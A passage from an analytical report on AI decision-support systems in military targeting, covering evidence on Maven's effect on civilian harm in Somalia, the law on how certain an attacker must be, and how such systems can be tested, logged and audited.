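Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to the increase in strikes by finding more targets, without making any strike less accurate. Shabibi considers the increase consistent with Maven's goals, which included finding more targets and attacking them sooner.

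The change in civilian harm per strike is also uncertain. If nine of the first 64 strikes and 31 of the next 153 hurt civilians, the share rose by about six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. One strike on a crowded place can also greatly change the number of deaths.

In March 2017 Trump also reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, who then led US special operations forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". The administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm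 from each one, even without new software.

The looser rules came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period covers about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. Comparing those nine months with the following two years would come closer to isolating Maven's effect, but would include fewer strikes.

Maven may also have started to affect strikes only some time after it arrived in Somalia. Kraus reports that special forces there disconnected the software at first. Manson writes that the first models correctly detected fewer than 30% of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of video from there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which suggests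 that the military accepted more risk there with an unproven tool.

Civilian death counts are disputed. New America, a Washington policy institute, counted between six and 31 civilian deaths from 219 strikes in Trump's first term, according to Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025). Airwars' minimum for two of those years is more than twice New America's maximum for all four. Monitors may disagree about which reports to believe and who was a civilian. Comparing a single monitor's counts over time is useful only if it applies the same standards throughout and local reporting remains about equally good.

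The Somalia figures therefore do not show whether Maven increased or reduced civilian deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges the other factors. The toll rose from 0.39 to 0.52 deaths per strike. If the looser rules alone would have raised it to 0.7, then Maven reduced harm. If the rules alone would have raised it only to 0.45, Maven made things worse. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy, is much better supported.

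### The case that better information reduces harm

Defenders of these systems argue that armed forces harm civilians largely through ignorance, and that software can give them better information. Asked about the Somalia findings, a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war, and described the US military as better prepared to win wars in a "precise" manner. The spokesperson cited no measured reduction in harm. The Somalia findings concern the early video-search algorithms of 2017–19, not Palantir's later platform.

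Albergotti argues that software can absorb far more information than a human staff, and that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search might have prevented the Minab strike. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want to automate the comparison of target data with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person.

With the invented figures above, an automatic search for school listings would give reviewers a short, useful list of about 28 of the 1,000 buildings. Eighteen would be schools and ten would be military buildings with mistaken listings. The search would miss the two schools that had no listing. It would work less well in places with poor maps, and an enemy could add false school listings to its bases. Still, this safeguard takes little effort, and the information it needed at Minab was public.

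Minab gives this argument some support, since the source who spoke to CNN said that a surveillance tool had already detected the change. That information did not reach the target database, and linking the tool to the database might have saved the school. But the alerts about old data did reach the platform, and commanders bypassed them. They might have bypassed one more alert too, unless it blocked approval until someone resolved it.

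Albergotti also compares military AI with driverless cars, which can have terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers overall. The comparison is of limited help because no armed force has published figures for strikes with and without machine support, whereas researchers can compare the crash rates of driverless and human-driven cars on similar roads. Faster targeting can also greatly increase the number of strikes, while safer cars don't usually lead people to drive 50 times as far. Albergotti accepts this point and warns that automation could, at worst, "make deadly errors at scale".

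### What data would test both claims

US Africa Command announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia between January and the end of November 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). As a result, nobody can use its figures to learn whether today's much-improved software has made those strikes safer.

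The Pentagon does still examine some allegations. A report that Congress requires it to write, which became public in August 2026, accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, as Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes. To make such reviews useful here, the Pentagon would need to add what software did in each case:

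- whether a machine first nominated the target, helped to identify it, or only ranked it or matched a weapon to it;
- the probability or score that staff saw, the date of the newest image, and any alerts they bypassed;
- the rules of engagement in force, the level of the officer who approved the strike, and how long the review took;
- what investigators later found, preferably investigators who did not know whether software had been involved.

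Comparing strikes with and without machine support would still not be enough, because staff may use software mainly for hurried attacks on moving targets, which are riskier anyway, or mainly for well-studied buildings, which are safer. The comparison should match strikes by type of target, place, weapon and rules. A better test would introduce a new safeguard, such as the automatic map check, on a random half of the target lists first. Commanders might object that this leaves the other half less protected, but that already happens when a new tool reaches some units before others.

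If one strike in five harms civilians without a safeguard, researchers would need about 200 strikes with the safeguard and 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that it halves the rate. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 in each group. Shabibi's 217 strikes are too few for either comparison, but the Iran campaign has produced more than enough if the military recorded the outcomes properly.

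Researchers should report civilian deaths both per strike and in total. They should also count targets that staff removed before any attack. If a map check finds 18 schools on a target list and commanders spare them, the benefit will not appear in any casualty record. Those who believe the software saves lives could strengthen their case by publishing how many targets such checks removed, with evidence that the buildings were civilian.

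## How certain does the law require an attacker to be?

International humanitarian law sets no numerical threshold for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. It requires attackers to treat people as civilians when in doubt, to verify targets as far as feasible, and to reach a conclusion that a reasonable commander could reach from the same information. Lawyers disagree about how much doubt these rules allow, and about whether a figure such as 90% can ever be enough by itself to satisfy them.

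### The rules on doubt

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. When in doubt, attackers must consider a person a civilian (Article 50) and must presume that the enemy is not using normally civilian objects, such as houses, schools and places of worship, for military action (Article 52). Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but Wolf (2025, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*) considers the duty to verify probably part of customary law, which binds all states.

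Neither the treaty's final text nor the ICRC's commentary on it specifies how much doubt rules out an attack, although some of the drafters wanted a sharper rule that soldiers could understand more easily. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that attackers may sometimes strike despite some doubt. They reject a literal reading of "in case of doubt" as contrary to long-standing state practice. Such a reading would forbid almost every attack, because some doubt nearly always remains.

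An attacker may be unsure what someone is doing. A drone operator may clearly see a man digging a hole beside a road without knowing whether he is planting a bomb. An attacker may also be unsure what the law allows. Schmitt and Schauss, like many states, hold that attackers may target any member of an organised armed group. The ICRC would limit lawful targets within the group to members with a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the fighting. Suppose a man has a 0.9 probability of being a member, and 70% of members like him have such a role. The probability that he is a lawful target is 0.9 on the first view and 0.63 on the second.

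The presumption of civilian status applies only when an attacker has doubts about a target. At Minab, anyone who trusted the old target record would have taken the school for a military building, so the presumption in favour of schools would not have applied. The duty to verify targets, by contrast, applies even when a commander feels certain.

States usually take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Looking for newer images may be feasible for a staff planning to bomb a building next week, but not for a patrol under fire that may have only seconds to decide.

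### What would a reasonable commander conclude?

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the reasonable commander test. The standard is what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions, acting in good faith on the information known at the time. A strike that kills civilians by mistake is therefore not automatically unlawful, and a commander who guesses may break the rules even if the target turns out to be a fighter.

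The test leaves commanders a wide margin, as *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* notes. It also depends on the information they receive. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* argues that analysts should tell decision-makers what remains uncertain and give them alternative explanations. If staff report a "launcher" and leave out a 19% chance that it is a lorry, the commander's belief may be reasonable even though the staff work was not. Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, so the staff also have a duty to verify.

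A commander who sees the score should ask whether it is calibrated, because a belief that relies on treating an unchecked score as a probability would be hard to call reasonable.

### The US position

In the first edition of its *Law of War Manual*, published in 2015, the Defense Department denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and encourage defenders to mix military targets with civilians. Academics and members of Congress criticised this, and the department reversed its position in July 2023. Its general counsel, Caroline Krass, described the presumption as a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

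*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) describes the revised rules, under which commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful, but there is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Commanders who meet these conditions and take feasible precautions may attack "even if they have some doubt".

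Attackers may not attack on "mere speculation". The department's example is a man of military age about whom nothing else is known. His age and sex may be relevant but are not enough. The check on Lavender's junior targets reportedly confirmed only that they were male, so by this standard it could not justify an attack. Any justification would have to come from Lavender's rating and the evidence behind it.

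The department's examples of feasible precautions include checking how reliable the information is, comparing locations with no-strike lists, and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and when new information arrives. The alerts about old data that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Iran campaign called for this kind of review. However, these steps are only examples, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances.

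Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former tactical intelligence officer, doubts that the revision gives commanders enough guidance. In the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, he compares the presumption with the presumption of innocence, which would mean little to a jury that did not know how much proof it needed to convict. "Good faith" usually means that a belief is honest, while "reasonable" means that the facts support it. The revised text does not make clear whether a commander's honest belief is enough if no reasonable commander would share it. Schmitt, writing in the same series, calls the approach sensible because it sometimes permits an attack despite some doubt. Other critics objected that any presumption might make American forces too cautious.

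### Should there be a minimum probability?

Suppose staff identify a man as a fighter with a well-calibrated probability of 0.9. In the first case, he is walking alone along a track. In the second, he is in a house with ten civilians, and staff expect a bomb to kill him and three of the civilians.

*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) proposes that attackers should need a "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in American civil lawsuits. Lawyers generally read this as more than 50%. The man meets this standard in both versions because the people around him do not change the evidence about who he is. The attacker would then have to judge, under the proportionality rule, whether the expected harm to the ten is excessive.

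Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, requires more certainty. Soldiers must at least reasonably believe the person is a combatant, and the certainty they need above that minimum rises with the harm a mistake would do. It must also reflect the moral difference between killing someone and failing to prevent a death. Except in rare cases, Haque would allow the targeted killing of someone who poses no immediate threat only if there is "conclusive reason" to believe the person is a combatant. A one in ten chance that the man on the track is a civilian would probably be too high. A mistake about the house would be even worse, because it would kill four civilians and no fighter.

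Haque is arguing against what he calls the "Balancing Approach", in which the required certainty depends on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. A simple version of it shows why he objects. Let V be the value of killing the man if he is a fighter, C the harm of killing him if he is a civilian, and B the expected harm to bystanders. The benefits then outweigh the harm if the probability p that he is a fighter satisfies

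p > (C + B) / (C + V).

Suppose a planner counts each civilian death as a loss of 1 and the death of this fighter as a gain of 3. If the man is alone, the planner needs at least a 25% probability that he is the fighter. The minimum rises to 50% if the strike will probably kill one bystander, 75% for two and 100% for three. At a probability of 90%, the planner would approve the strike on the track and refuse the one on the house.

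Haque finds results like the 25% minimum unacceptable because they would let soldiers deliberately kill a man who was three times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. The answer for the house also depends heavily on the value the planner assigns to the fighter's death. If that value is 5 instead of 3, the minimum with three bystander deaths falls to 67% and the strike goes ahead, although the evidence about the man has not changed. The law does not specify which value is right. The formula also differs from the legal test, which is whether the harm to civilians would be "excessive".

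Schmitt and Schauss also use formulas to show how the parts of a targeting decision depend on one another, but they warn against treating the formulas as mechanical calculations. They reject a single threshold of certainty and leave the commander to decide when there is enough.

The case supports that view. A 90% probability might be enough to attack the man on the track if he is setting up a mortar, but not if a drone could follow him for another hour. The attacker may do best to wait until the man in the house leaves. A rule based only on the probability and the number of bystanders would not account for how urgent the threat is or whether the attacker can wait.

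Without a numerical standard, one commander may treat 60% certainty as enough while another insists on 95%, and reviewers could not easily tell that their standards differed. Software also makes a threshold unavoidable, because someone must choose the score above which a name goes on a list, even if the commander never sees that number. A published minimum could therefore help staff reject weak cases, as long as they do not treat reaching it as permission to strike.

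### One person and a group's error rate

If a check finds that 900 of the 1,000 people on a list belong to an armed group, the chance that a particular person on the list is a member may still be higher or lower than 90%.

The list may contain very different people, though. Suppose 100 of them have recently fled their homes and only 40 of these are members, while 860 of the other 900 are. A displaced man on the list then has a 40% chance of being a member, and anyone else about 96%. A commander who knows that a man is displaced cannot reasonably rely on the average of 90%. But the man also belongs to many other groups, such as taxi drivers or people with two phones, and each may have a different rate. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing which group's rate to use the reference class problem.

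Some philosophers think there is a deeper problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on the group. In a well-known puzzle, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have bought tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, picked at random, for getting in without paying. The probability that he didn't pay is 50.1%, so the claim is more likely than not to be true. Yet most people think the court should reject it, because the evidence would be the same if he had paid.

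A machine rating is better evidence than this because it uses the man's own calls and movements. But the 90% figure for the list is the same for the 900 members and the 100 others. If a wrongly listed man asked why the army believed he was a fighter, the answer that nine in ten people on the list are fighters would include nothing specific to him.

The reply is that all evidence is in some sense statistical. A court trusts an eyewitness because people who had a clear view are usually right. Wolf makes a similar point about uniforms. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's armed forces, and a uniform is only a "proxy feature" that usually goes with membership. The link is never perfect, so an attacker can only say that someone is probably a target. Several weak proxies together may be as informative as one strong one. Even direct evidence has an error rate, since a camera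 that detects people carrying ammunition will sometimes mistake a toolbox for an ammunition box.

This reply shows that evidence with an error rate can still be useful, but not that all evidence with the same error rate is equally fair to use. Civilians can usually avoid wearing an enemy uniform or carrying mortar rounds, but they often have to change address when bombs hit their street.

The duty to verify settles many of these cases in practice. A list's accuracy indicates how far to trust it, but Article 57 still requires staff to look for evidence about the particular man if they feasibly can. If he is asleep at home and poses no immediate threat, they can usually keep watching. The philosophical dispute matters most when they cannot learn anything more and must either strike or let him go.

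### Precautions before anyone sees a name

Wolf argues that the duty to verify begins long before someone reviews a decision support system's output, the stage that most discussion of precautions concerns. Armed forces must decide which class of people they may lawfully attack, how to sort people into that class, which features to use, whether each person belongs, and finally who and where that person is. A mistake at any of these stages can kill a civilian, so the duty must cover them all. Otherwise, an attacker could satisfy it by carefully establishing that a factory is a lawful target, even if it then ordered pilots to bomb from so high that they could not tell that factory from the civilian one next door.

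The first precaution Wolf proposes for choosing features is to measure how many people the system wrongly flags. Without that figure, a commander cannot tell whether further precautions are worthwhile. If the system makes very many errors and reviewers do not correct them, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids outright.

If the error rate is lower, Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Suppose a slower version of the software would halve the errors. On a list of 1,000 people, it would spare 100 civilians if two in ten of those flagged are civilians, but only five if one in 100 are. The law might therefore require the delay in the first case but not in the second. The benefit also depends on the size of the list. Halving a 1% error rate would spare 185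 people on a list of 37,000.

This reading lets armed forces consider the burden a precaution places on them, so a hurried staff could call almost any check too burdensome. Wolf limits this by adding that an attack without the precaution must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality.

Choosing the threshold is also a precaution. In Wolf's example, a person who matches every feature has a 99% probability of being a target, but only half of the real targets match every feature. Accepting partial matches would find more targets but also flag more civilians. Wolf wants commanders to quantify both effects before they decide, but he doesn't say what probability would be sufficient. He uses the reports about Lavender as an illustration without claiming they are accurate. He also treats Lavender's ratings from 1 to 100 as probabilities, which would be correct only if the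 army had calibrated them.

Wolf distinguishes two ways for a reviewer to catch errors. The reviewer can run a plausibility test, which means looking at some of the same data and asking whether the result seems right, or can check information the software did not use. Suppose the second kind of check correctly identifies 95% of fighters but wrongly identifies 10% of civilians as fighters. If the software flagged 100 people, each with a 90% probability of being a fighter, the check would remove nine of the ten civilians and four or five of the 90 fighters. Each person still flagged would have about a 99% probability of being a fighter. If such a check took an hour and the targets were not about to attack anyone, it would be hard to argue that the check was infeasible.

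### Can software count what is proportionate?

Dorsey accepts that decision support can help protect civilians, but warns that it may reduce proportionality to arithmetic. Her main example is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths below which an officer may approve a strike without asking a higher level of command. It does not depend on artificial intelligence. The United States and some of its allies have used such limits. An Israeli officer told Abraham that the limit was 20 civilian deaths for a strike on anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two.

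In the invented case, staff expect three bystanders to die in the house. A local commander could approve the strike if the cutoff were five, but it would go to a superior if the cutoff were two. Neither cutoff determines whether the strike is legal, because three deaths might be excessive if the target is a junior guard but not if he is about to launch a missile at a city. The cutoff also doesn't account for the one in ten chance that the man himself is a civilian.

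Dorsey fears that officers will nonetheless start to treat the number as the answer. If a casualty estimate is produced early in the targeting cycle, the commander may adjust it too little when new information arrives. Commanders who repeatedly follow recommendations may also lose the skill of weighing these questions themselves. These risks are plausible, but Dorsey argues for them without testing how commanders behave.

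Dorsey also goes too far in suggesting that this kind of data processing leaves no room for uncertainty. Software can present a range, such as zero to ten deaths, and the top of the range may matter more to a commander than the average. She argues more convincingly that no such range can show how many deaths a given military advantage justifies. That is a value judgement, and hiding it in a cutoff or a weight makes it harder to challenge.

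In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, because the law binds them and not the software. Machine outputs "can inform but must not displace" that judgement. A person who attacks solely because of an output is rubber-stamping it. The ICRC also expects people to consider all the information reasonably available, including the output, so a commander should not ignore a machine's warning either.

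### When better software becomes a duty

The duty to take precautions can also favour using software. Wolf treats the choice between human analysts and a decision support system as a precaution. In his main example, the humans work more slowly but make fewer mistakes, so choosing them may protect civilians. But he sees no reason why software must always be less accurate. By the same reasoning, if a force has a system that makes fewer mistakes, the law may require it to use that system when feasible.

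Some older support for this comes from the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor. It wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. The ICRC urges armed forces to consider tools designed to protect civilians, for instance by tracking where civilians are or recognising protective emblems, but it does not claim that they must use artificial intelligence.

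The argument depends on evidence that the software is more accurate in the conditions where the force will use it, and armed forces have published almost no such evidence. A lower error rate may also fail to protect civilians if the software greatly increases the number of targets.

The case for a duty to use software is therefore strongest when the software checks targets people have already chosen and cannot add new ones. An automatic search for schools on a target list is one example. A force that already had such a tool, and could run it in minutes before a planned strike, would struggle to explain why using it was not feasible.

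## How can such a system be tested and audited?

Auditors of a decision support system must establish whether its outputs are right often enough for the decisions people base on them. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide the case for trusting a system into a claim about what it can do, evidence from tests, and an argument for why the test results should hold in use. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, they concluded that the argument is the weakest part of the case for agentic AI, software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. The argument can also be weak for a simple classifier. A score of 95% on 2,000 test images is good evidence about next week's targets only if next week's vehicles, terrain and weather resemble those in the images.

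### What auditors should examine, in order

Suppose a developer tests a launcher detector on a collection of images. It flags 2,000 vehicles, and 1,900 of them (95%) are labeled as launchers. Auditors should start with the definition of "launcher", because every later figure depends on it. If they find that 100 of the 1,900 are unarmed training vehicles, then only 1,800 of the flagged vehicles (90%) are the working launchers that a commander trying to stop missile attacks is looking for.

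Next they check the source and age of the images. They find that 600 of the flagged vehicles appear in footage from the same flights as the training data, so the detector may have learned those scenes. It was correct on 588 of those 600 and on 1,212 of the other 1,400, or 87%.

Auditors can then check calibration on recent, independent cases. They freeze the model, record its probabilities for new vehicles, and only afterwards establish what each vehicle was, using evidence the model did not have. The cases should be recent because the enemy's equipment and habits change, and independent because 50 images of one parked launcher amount to little more than one case.

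The next thing to measure is the error rate for each place and group. Of the 188 wrong flags, 60 might be among 1,000 vehicles in the desert (6%) and 128 among 400 on farmland (32%). The average of 87% correct would then be too low for the desert and far too high for the farmland. For systems that rate people, the ICRC lists civilians whom a biased output could put at greater risk, including people of a certain age and gender, people with disabilities, and those who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers.

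Auditors should also test the system under changed conditions, such as fog, decoys, jamming or the loss of a data source, to see whether its stated probabilities fall as errors increase. The ICRC warns that machine learning can fail in ways nobody can anticipate in testing, so passing shows only that the system worked under the conditions tested. The most useful result may be a written list of limits, such as "do not use in snow".

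Last, auditors need to know what people did with the output. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that a system's technical measures may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. On the farmland, 272 of the 400 flags were right. If reviewers reject 100 of the wrong flags and 12 of the right ones, 90% of the remaining flags are right. If they reject only ten wrong ones, 70% are right.

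### Why the truth is seldom known

All these checks require cases where someone has established the true answer. Weather forecasters learn it the next day, but a targeting staff may never learn it.

The first gap is in data about people who have been struck. Analysts who assess battle damage usually establish whether the weapon destroyed the building, not whether the man inside was a fighter. RUSI argues that findings from each strike should go back into the models, because otherwise a model will repeat its errors and may get worse as conditions change. It also cites +972 Magazine's report that the Israeli army abolished damage assessments for strikes on junior militants. RUSI thinks it would be fairly easy to verify deaths from particular strikes in Gaza using journalists' reports, health ministry records and Israel's own surveillance. That would establish who died, but often not whether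 they belonged to an armed group.

There is an even larger gap in testing for the people a system does not flag, because nobody has a reason to look at them. Unless staff check a random sample of this group, they cannot estimate how many fighters the system misses, and engineers cannot correct whatever makes it miss them.

Investigating only the strikes that attract complaints is a poor way to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose relatives or journalists question 100 of 1,000 strikes, and investigators examine those 100 and find 30 misidentifications. The error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 3%, if the other 900 were right, to 93%, if they were all wrong. A random sample of 100 would have given a much better estimate.

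The most damaging problem arises when engineers use approved outputs as training labels for the next model. Suppose a system flags 1,000 men as members of an armed group, 100 of them wrongly, and hurried reviewers reject only 20 of the 100. The files now list 980 "confirmed" members, including 80 who are not. If engineers also test the next model against those files, it can repeat all 80 mistakes and still score 100%. If many of the 80 had recently fled their homes, the new model may also treat a change of address as stronger evidence of membership and flag more displaced people. Reviewers will approve most of them, and the files will then seem to confirm that a change of address is a sign of membership.

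Engineers can prevent much of this by recording where each label came from. A label based on a captured membership roll should not count as the same kind of evidence as one based on a machine nomination approved after 20 seconds, and nobody should use the second kind to test a model.

Better evidence is sometimes available. Troops who advance into an area can inspect the vehicles that software flagged there, although the enemy will probably have driven the working launchers away. Captured documents can confirm some identities. For targets that are not urgent, staff could thoroughly investigate a random sample before anyone decides on a strike. This is the soundest method, and it might also save some of the people in the sample.

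### The cost of confirming a low error rate

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, auditors need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

randomly chosen cases. For an error rate of 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000025, or about 1,500. Only about 15 of those cases would be errors. If it takes an analyst four hours to verify one case independently, the whole sample takes about 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. And the result covers one version of the system in one set of conditions. Four regions would need about 6,000 cases if auditors wanted the same precision in each.

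The smaller test for an error rate below 1% requires about 300 random cases with no errors. Even a system that is wrong only once in 1,000 cases would fail it about a quarter of the time.

It is much easier to show that a system is bad. If a developer claims an error rate of 1% and the true rate is 10%, a random sample of 50 will contain five errors on average, and a sample with that many errors would almost never occur if the claim were true. An armed force that says it cannot carry out 1,500 checks can still check 50 and find out whether its software is badly wrong.

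The checkers must also be more accurate than the system. If they catch every real error but also mark one correct case in 100 as wrong, a true error rate of 1% will look like 2%, however many cases they check.

### What the logs must contain

When a strike goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the software produced and what people knew at the time. The table lists the minimum they would need.

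| Log entry | What investigators can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Data sources, with dates and versions | Whether a record was out of date, or has changed since |
| Model version and settings | Whether earlier test results apply |
| Score, error estimate and threshold | Whether the case was borderline, and whether someone had lowered the threshold |
| The screen as the reviewer saw it | Whether the uncertainty and any alerts were visible |
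| Reviewer's name, start and finish times, other evidence opened | Whether there was time for a check, and whether it was independent of the score |
| Decision, reason and later findings | Whether the decision was sound, and whether it was right |

Investigators need the model's input data as it stood on the day of a strike, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Suppose a man's score was 0.83 that day, partly because of a wrong address that an analyst corrected a week later. If the correction overwrote the old address, rerunning the model might produce 0.41, and investigators could not tell whether the original score came from the wrong address or from a software fault.

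Logs should also cover the cases that reviewers rejected and a random sample of those the system never flagged. Someone outside the unit should hold the logs, so that nobody under investigation can edit them. After the Minab strike, a log of bypassed alerts could have settled a claim that still depends on anonymous sources. Proposals in the US Senate would require certain records and a repository of incidents.

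Even a complete log can't show how closely a reviewer read a file, because the file may have been open for ten minutes while the reviewer was on the telephone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also caution that auditors may not be able to tell with high confidence why an opaque model produced its output, even when they know exactly what data went in.

### When a test result expires

A test result applies to one version of a system, used in one way. Suppose a detector is wrong about 5% of the vehicles it flags, both in the desert and in towns. After engineers retrain it on new desert footage, it is wrong 2% of the time in the desert but 14% in towns, because it has lost some of what it had learned about towns. If three quarters of the test cases are from the desert, the overall error rate is still 5%, and a commander who sees only that figure will think nothing has changed.

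Changes outside the model can also invalidate a test. Staff may lower the threshold, connect a new source of phone data, or redesign the screen so that reviewers no longer see the second most likely label. Richard and colleagues note that an AI agent that keeps a memory of past work changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it.

They recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires and making someone responsible for the uncertainty that remains. For a launcher detector, a test result might expire after six months, or sooner if the model, the threshold or a main data source changes, or if the share of vehicles the detector flags rises by half.

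Verifying enough cases to test each new version is hard when updates are fast. When Maven's suppliers retrained its algorithms overnight for Ukraine in 2022, nobody could have verified 1,500 new cases by morning. One compromise is to run the new version alongside the old one without showing staff the new version's output. If the two give the same yes-or-no answer on 1,940 of 2,000 cases, any difference in accuracy comes from the other 60. Checking only those 60 shows which version was more accurate on the 2,000 cases, but not how often either is wrong.

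### American guidance and its gaps

The Department of Defense has plenty of guidance on testing. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, when engineers can still fix problems. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which examines whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes tying each claim about a system to evidence, such as the origin of its training data, and keeping that evidence up to date after the system enters service.

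A programme office may not apply such guidance. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the software acquisition pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They invented a programme that combines images, radar and intercepted signals into targeting recommendations for a human operator, and traced it through the documents and decisions that the planning phase requires. For each of five concerns, they judged whether the rules gave staff explicit guidance, partial guidance or none.

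| Concern | Guidance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents |
| Data | Partial | No minimum content on origin, labelling quality or versions |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No clear duty to link each release to its data, model and settings |
| Updates and monitoring | Partial | No standard trigger for retraining or fresh approval |
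| Human oversight | Partial | No dedicated document or review gate |

The Pentagon's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy call for human oversight. But Lugo and Davis found no fixed mechanism in the pathway's core instruction for verifying, before development begins, that people will be able to supervise and override the system. An office could therefore pass through the planning phase without an oversight plan, although a conscientious one could write its own. They also warn that staff may treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update and skip the checks it needs.

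For comparison, the study traced an ordinary flight-planning program through the same process and found the guidance generally sufficient, because a planner can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather. This makes it more likely the gaps are specific to AI. However, only one analyst did the rating, and the study covers only the planning phase of an invented programme. It shows that the rules allow weak oversight, but not how often weak oversight occurs in real programmes.

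### Who is left to do the testing?

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation is its independent authority on whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and was cut to 30.

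*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. The testing office's staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. According to Breaking Defense, one of the gaps in expertise was electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that can mislead a targeting system.

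The office oversaw 173 programmes in May 2025 and afterwards removed 90 from its list. The Pentagon had cancelled some of the 90 and merged others, so not all of them lost oversight they needed. Even with the shorter list, and assuming the office added no new programmes, its load rose from about 1.6 programmes per filled civilian post to about 2.8. GAO's evidence on the added risk comes mainly from the remaining staff. Its published summary does not cite a weapon that failed as a result, though a missed fault may take years to appear.

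Systems that the Pentagon wants quickly may get the least scrutiny. Many go through the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the traditional steps. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of this route, but that its oversight list in February 2026 included only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. Staff told GAO they feared that the armed services could use the route to avoid some tests. GAO suggests that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these and other non-major programmes, including classified ones.

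In a separate report, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, such as involving testers when a programme plans its purchases and getting continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

Meanwhile, the testing workload is growing. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. According to Richard and colleagues, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" in its announcement. An agentic system like this needs more testing than a fixed classifier, and the testing has to be repeated.

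### The British directive

Britain has a single directive for all military AI, JSP 936, which covers both object detection and decision support. Its first part, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do.

Several of its requirements match the audit described above. Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model. Staff must record where the data came from. After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new, which would catch the detector that improved in the desert and got worse in towns. They must monitor the system's performance and whether conditions still match those it was approved for. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must take it out of use until someone at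 the appropriate level has reviewed it.

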